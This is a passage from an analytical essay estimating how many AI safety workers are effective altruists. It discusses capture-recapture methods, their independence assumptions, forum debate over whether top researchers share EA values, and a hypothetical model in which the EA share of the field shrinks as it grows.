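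A broader definition of the field can make the percentage much smaller. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) searched conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Even if all 763 effective altruists in the high estimate were among those authors, they would make up less than 4% of them. But 46% of the papers matched only ethics keywords, so a large share of these authors fall outside AI safety as most of the counts define it. A critic could make the share look large or small by choosing Hilton's 400 or these 20,690 as the denominator.

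### Estimating the field from two overlapping lists

If the size of the field is the main problem, a method from ecology might help. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count how many have marks. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

Two lists of names can take the place of the two catches. If n₁ people are on one list, n₂ are on the other and m are on both, the estimated total is

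N ≈ n₁n₂ ÷ m

If two lists of 500 names share 250, the estimated size of the field is 1,000. If they share only 50, the estimate is 5,000, because each list is missing most of the people on the other.

Epidemiologists use the same method to count cases of disease. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which applied it to two patient databases, gives four conditions for the method to work. The population must be clearly defined, researchers must be able to match records of the same person across lists, the lists must be independent of each other, and everyone must have the same chance of appearing on a given list.

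All four conditions would be hard to meet in AI safety. Researchers disagree about who belongs to the field, and AI Watch needed automatic checks to find people listed under two versions of their name. The lists are also not independent, since McAleese had help from MATS and Hilton used McAleese's list. Lastly, effective altruists are more likely than other safety workers to appear on almost any list that people in the community make.

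A hypothetical field of 3,000 people, a third of them effective altruists, illustrates how this last problem affects the estimate. List A comes from the staff pages of safety organisations, and list B is the attendance list of a conference with ties to EA.

| | Effective altruists | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| On list A | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| On list B | 400 | 100 | 500 |
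| On both | 240 | 20 | 260 |
| Estimate from the overlap | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,923 |

The formula gives 1,000 × 500 ÷ 260, or 1,923 people, which is more than a third too low. The overlap is large because both lists draw heavily on the same 1,000 people, but under the formula a large overlap implies that the lists have found nearly everyone. Effective altruists are also overrepresented, making up 760 (61%) of the 1,240 people on the two lists combined, compared with a true share of 33%.

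The same thing happens in medicine. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes hospital doctors who record a diagnosis in one database and are often also responsible for reporting the case to another. A patient in the first database is therefore more likely to be in the second, which makes the estimated number of cases too low. The review strongly recommends using at least three sources, because it is impossible to tell from two lists alone whether they depend on each other.

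In the invented field, researchers would get the right estimate if they knew who was an effective altruist and applied the formula separately to effective altruists and to the others, as the table shows. But only 20 of the others are on both lists, so chance has a large effect, and the 95% interval for the others would run from about 1,200 to 2,600. Separate estimates also assume that, within each group, being on one list doesn't change the chance of being on the other. A safety organisation might well send its whole staff to the conference, which would break that assumption.

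No amount of data from two lists can show whether they are independent. In the example, 740 people are only on list A, 240 are only on list B, 260 are on both, and an unknown number are on neither. If the lists are independent, the number on neither is 740 × 240 ÷ 260, or about 683. If the odds of being on list B are θ times as high for people on list A as for everyone else, the number on neither is 683 × θ. The total is then 1,923 if θ is 1, about 3,000 if it is 2.6, and about 4,650 if it is 5. All three values of θ fit the observed names perfectly.

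*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) makes this point in general terms and concludes that researchers who cannot find a suitable assumption should not publish an estimate. For AI safety, two community lists could still give a rough minimum if their compilers used the same definition and most of the names on both lists were there because of shared connections. A better pair would be a list of staff at safety organisations and a list of authors from the large machine learning conferences, since effective altruists have no obvious advantage in getting a paper accepted. However, policy staff rarely publish at such conferences and many academics never work for a safety organisation, so the overlap could be too small and the estimate too high.

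### Whether leading researchers are effective altruists in all but name

Some people in the movement think that effective altruists do a disproportionate amount of the best work, and that a headcount is therefore the wrong measure. Commenters on Koehler's essay make several versions of this argument.

Koehler, who directs the web programme at 80,000 Hours but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the effort to make AGI go well still needs EA because EA is fairly good at producing people who reason flexibly and in openly moral terms. Koehler gives three reasons why the work needs such people. Nobody knows which projects will help, so people have to keep reconsidering what they do. Advanced AI will also raise moral questions that common sense has never had to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have. Finally, the field is full of money and power, which pull people away from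 doing the right thing. Koehler accepts that people can behave well without explicit moral reasoning, but thinks this works mainly in familiar situations.

This claim is about values and habits of thought, not how many safety workers have them. If anything, it is slight evidence against the whole field sharing EA values, since there would be less reason to recruit people who think like effective altruists if nearly everyone in AI safety already did. Koehler also describes a separate AI safety community, at universities, companies and policy organisations, that prefers concrete professional work to large moral questions, but admits to not knowing the other communities deeply.

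Eli Rose, who analysed Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, commented that effective altruists in AI safety were still "person-for-person outperforming", for example in founding new research agendas. Rose funds work in both communities and gives no measure of performance. If effective altruists make up 25% of the field and each produces twice as much useful work as anyone else, they produce 40% of the total. Even if Rose is right, someone who estimates the share of effective altruists from who did the most important work could therefore easily overestimate it.

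A commenter called calebp went further, claiming that the vast majority of people doing top-tier AI safety work are roughly effective altruists. The commenter named more than a dozen prominent people, including Neel Nanda and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, but conceded that some of them would not use the label. The commenter based the claim on shared values: altruism, ambition, willingness to take strange ideas seriously, and scope sensitivity, which means caring more about a problem the more people it affects.

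The list is weak evidence. calebp chose people who had posted or commented on the EA Forum, which guarantees some contact with the movement, and acknowledged knowing a lot of effective altruists. The reasoning may also be circular. calebp thinks that scope sensitivity and openness to strange ideas may be essential for the most important work, and anyone who believes this will tend to rank people with those traits highly. The traits would then be common among highly ranked people partly because they were used to rank them.

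Another commenter, David T, raised a related objection. If "top tier" means research institutes devoted to preventing an AI catastrophe, he expected most of their staff to be close to EA, because the movement considers those institutes the best places to work and steers people towards them, while people with a general interest in AI have many well-paid alternatives. If safety research includes cultural bias or effects on jobs, he expected the share of effective altruists to be very low. A third participant, titotal, thought the people who build AGI shape it most, and would not say that almost all of the people at the top AI companies hold EA-style values. calebp replied that the claim was about people with a positive influence, but whether an influence is positive again depends on who is judging.

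A fairer test would choose the leading researchers by a rule that nobody in the dispute controls, such as citations of safety papers by authors outside the field. Interviewers could then ask researchers about their values without knowing how each one ranked. Until someone tries this, calebp's claim is plausible for a small circle around institutes like Redwood but untested beyond it. Even if the claim is true, it would have little effect on the share for the whole field. If the top tier has 100 people and all of them hold EA values, they make up about 4% of a field of 2,373.

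Claims about individual companies need the same caution. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* argues that the company plays down its connection to effective altruism. It reports that many early and senior employees identify as effective altruists, and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. It contrasts this with a remark by Amanda Askell, an early employee, that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". This evidence is about the company's history and leadership. Even if its first 50 employees had all been effective altruists and had all stayed, they would be only 2.5% of a staff of about 2,000, so Askell's remark could fairly describe most people's working day.

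Holly Elmore, who also took part in the discussion of Koehler's essay, called EA's work on AI safety "a talent program for Anthropic". She was complaining about where effective altruists go. Even if they all wanted to work at Anthropic, they could still be a minority of its safety staff.

### A rising number and a falling share

Other writers think AI safety is outgrowing effective altruism. Their claims also concern different kinds of connection between the two, so several can be true alongside Koehler's.

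*Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, by the movement's co-founder William MacAskill, describes AI safety as having become a field of its own. This description is about institutions, which can be separate from EA and still employ many effective altruists. An anonymous writer, whose note Koehler published with the essay, thought that people no longer needed EA to persuade them to work on AI safety, whereas earlier recruits had to be "weird enough" to see the problem before it was everywhere. A participant in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* met one such newer recruit in 2023, who had completed an AI safety fellowship without realising that EA conferences discussed the subject.

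*The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. This change lowers the share who identify with EA but not the share who entered the field through it. These people may also still hold EA values, in which case calebp would still count them as effective altruists.

In a comment under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese said he suspected that the number of people working on safety in academia had grown faster than the number at new EA organisations. The rapid rise in conference papers fits that view, though it doesn't show how many of their authors are effective altruists.

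The share of effective altruists in AI safety can fall even if their number does not. It falls whenever they make up a smaller part of the newcomers than of the people already in the field. *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* cites figures from the Centre for Effective Altruism's progress report for 2026 that show growing engagement with the movement, though its author fears that EA is dying in a sense that has little to do with membership.

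Suppose that AI safety had 400 workers in 2022 and grew by 40% a year, as McAleese's two counts imply. Assume that 60% of the original workers (240) had entered through EA and still identified with it, and that the same is true of 20% of newcomers. Assume also that each year one in ten of those who identify with EA stops doing so, and that nobody leaves the field. All of these assumptions are invented except the starting size and growth rate.

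| Year | AI safety workers | Entered through EA | Share | Identify with EA | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 400 | 240 | 60% | 240 | 60% |
| 2023 | 560 | 272 | 49% | 248 | 44% |
| 2024 | 784 | 317 | 40% | 268 | 34% |
| 2025 | 1,098 | 380 | 35% | 304 | 28% |
| 2026 | 1,537 | 467 | 30% | 361 | 24% |

In four years, the number of people who entered the field through EA nearly doubles, while their share of it halves. A university group organiser could therefore be right that more students than ever are going into AI safety, and a professor could also be right that fewer and fewer of the safety researchers they meet are effective altruists.

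80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on AI risk in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. Even if all of the few dozen were effective altruists and none has left, they are now about 3% of the workers on McAleese's list. The movement's part in founding AI safety is therefore very poor evidence about who works in it today, and who has joined recently matters far more. If the trends in the table continued, the share who entered through EA would approach 20%, the same as among newcomers, and the share who identify with EA would approach 16%.
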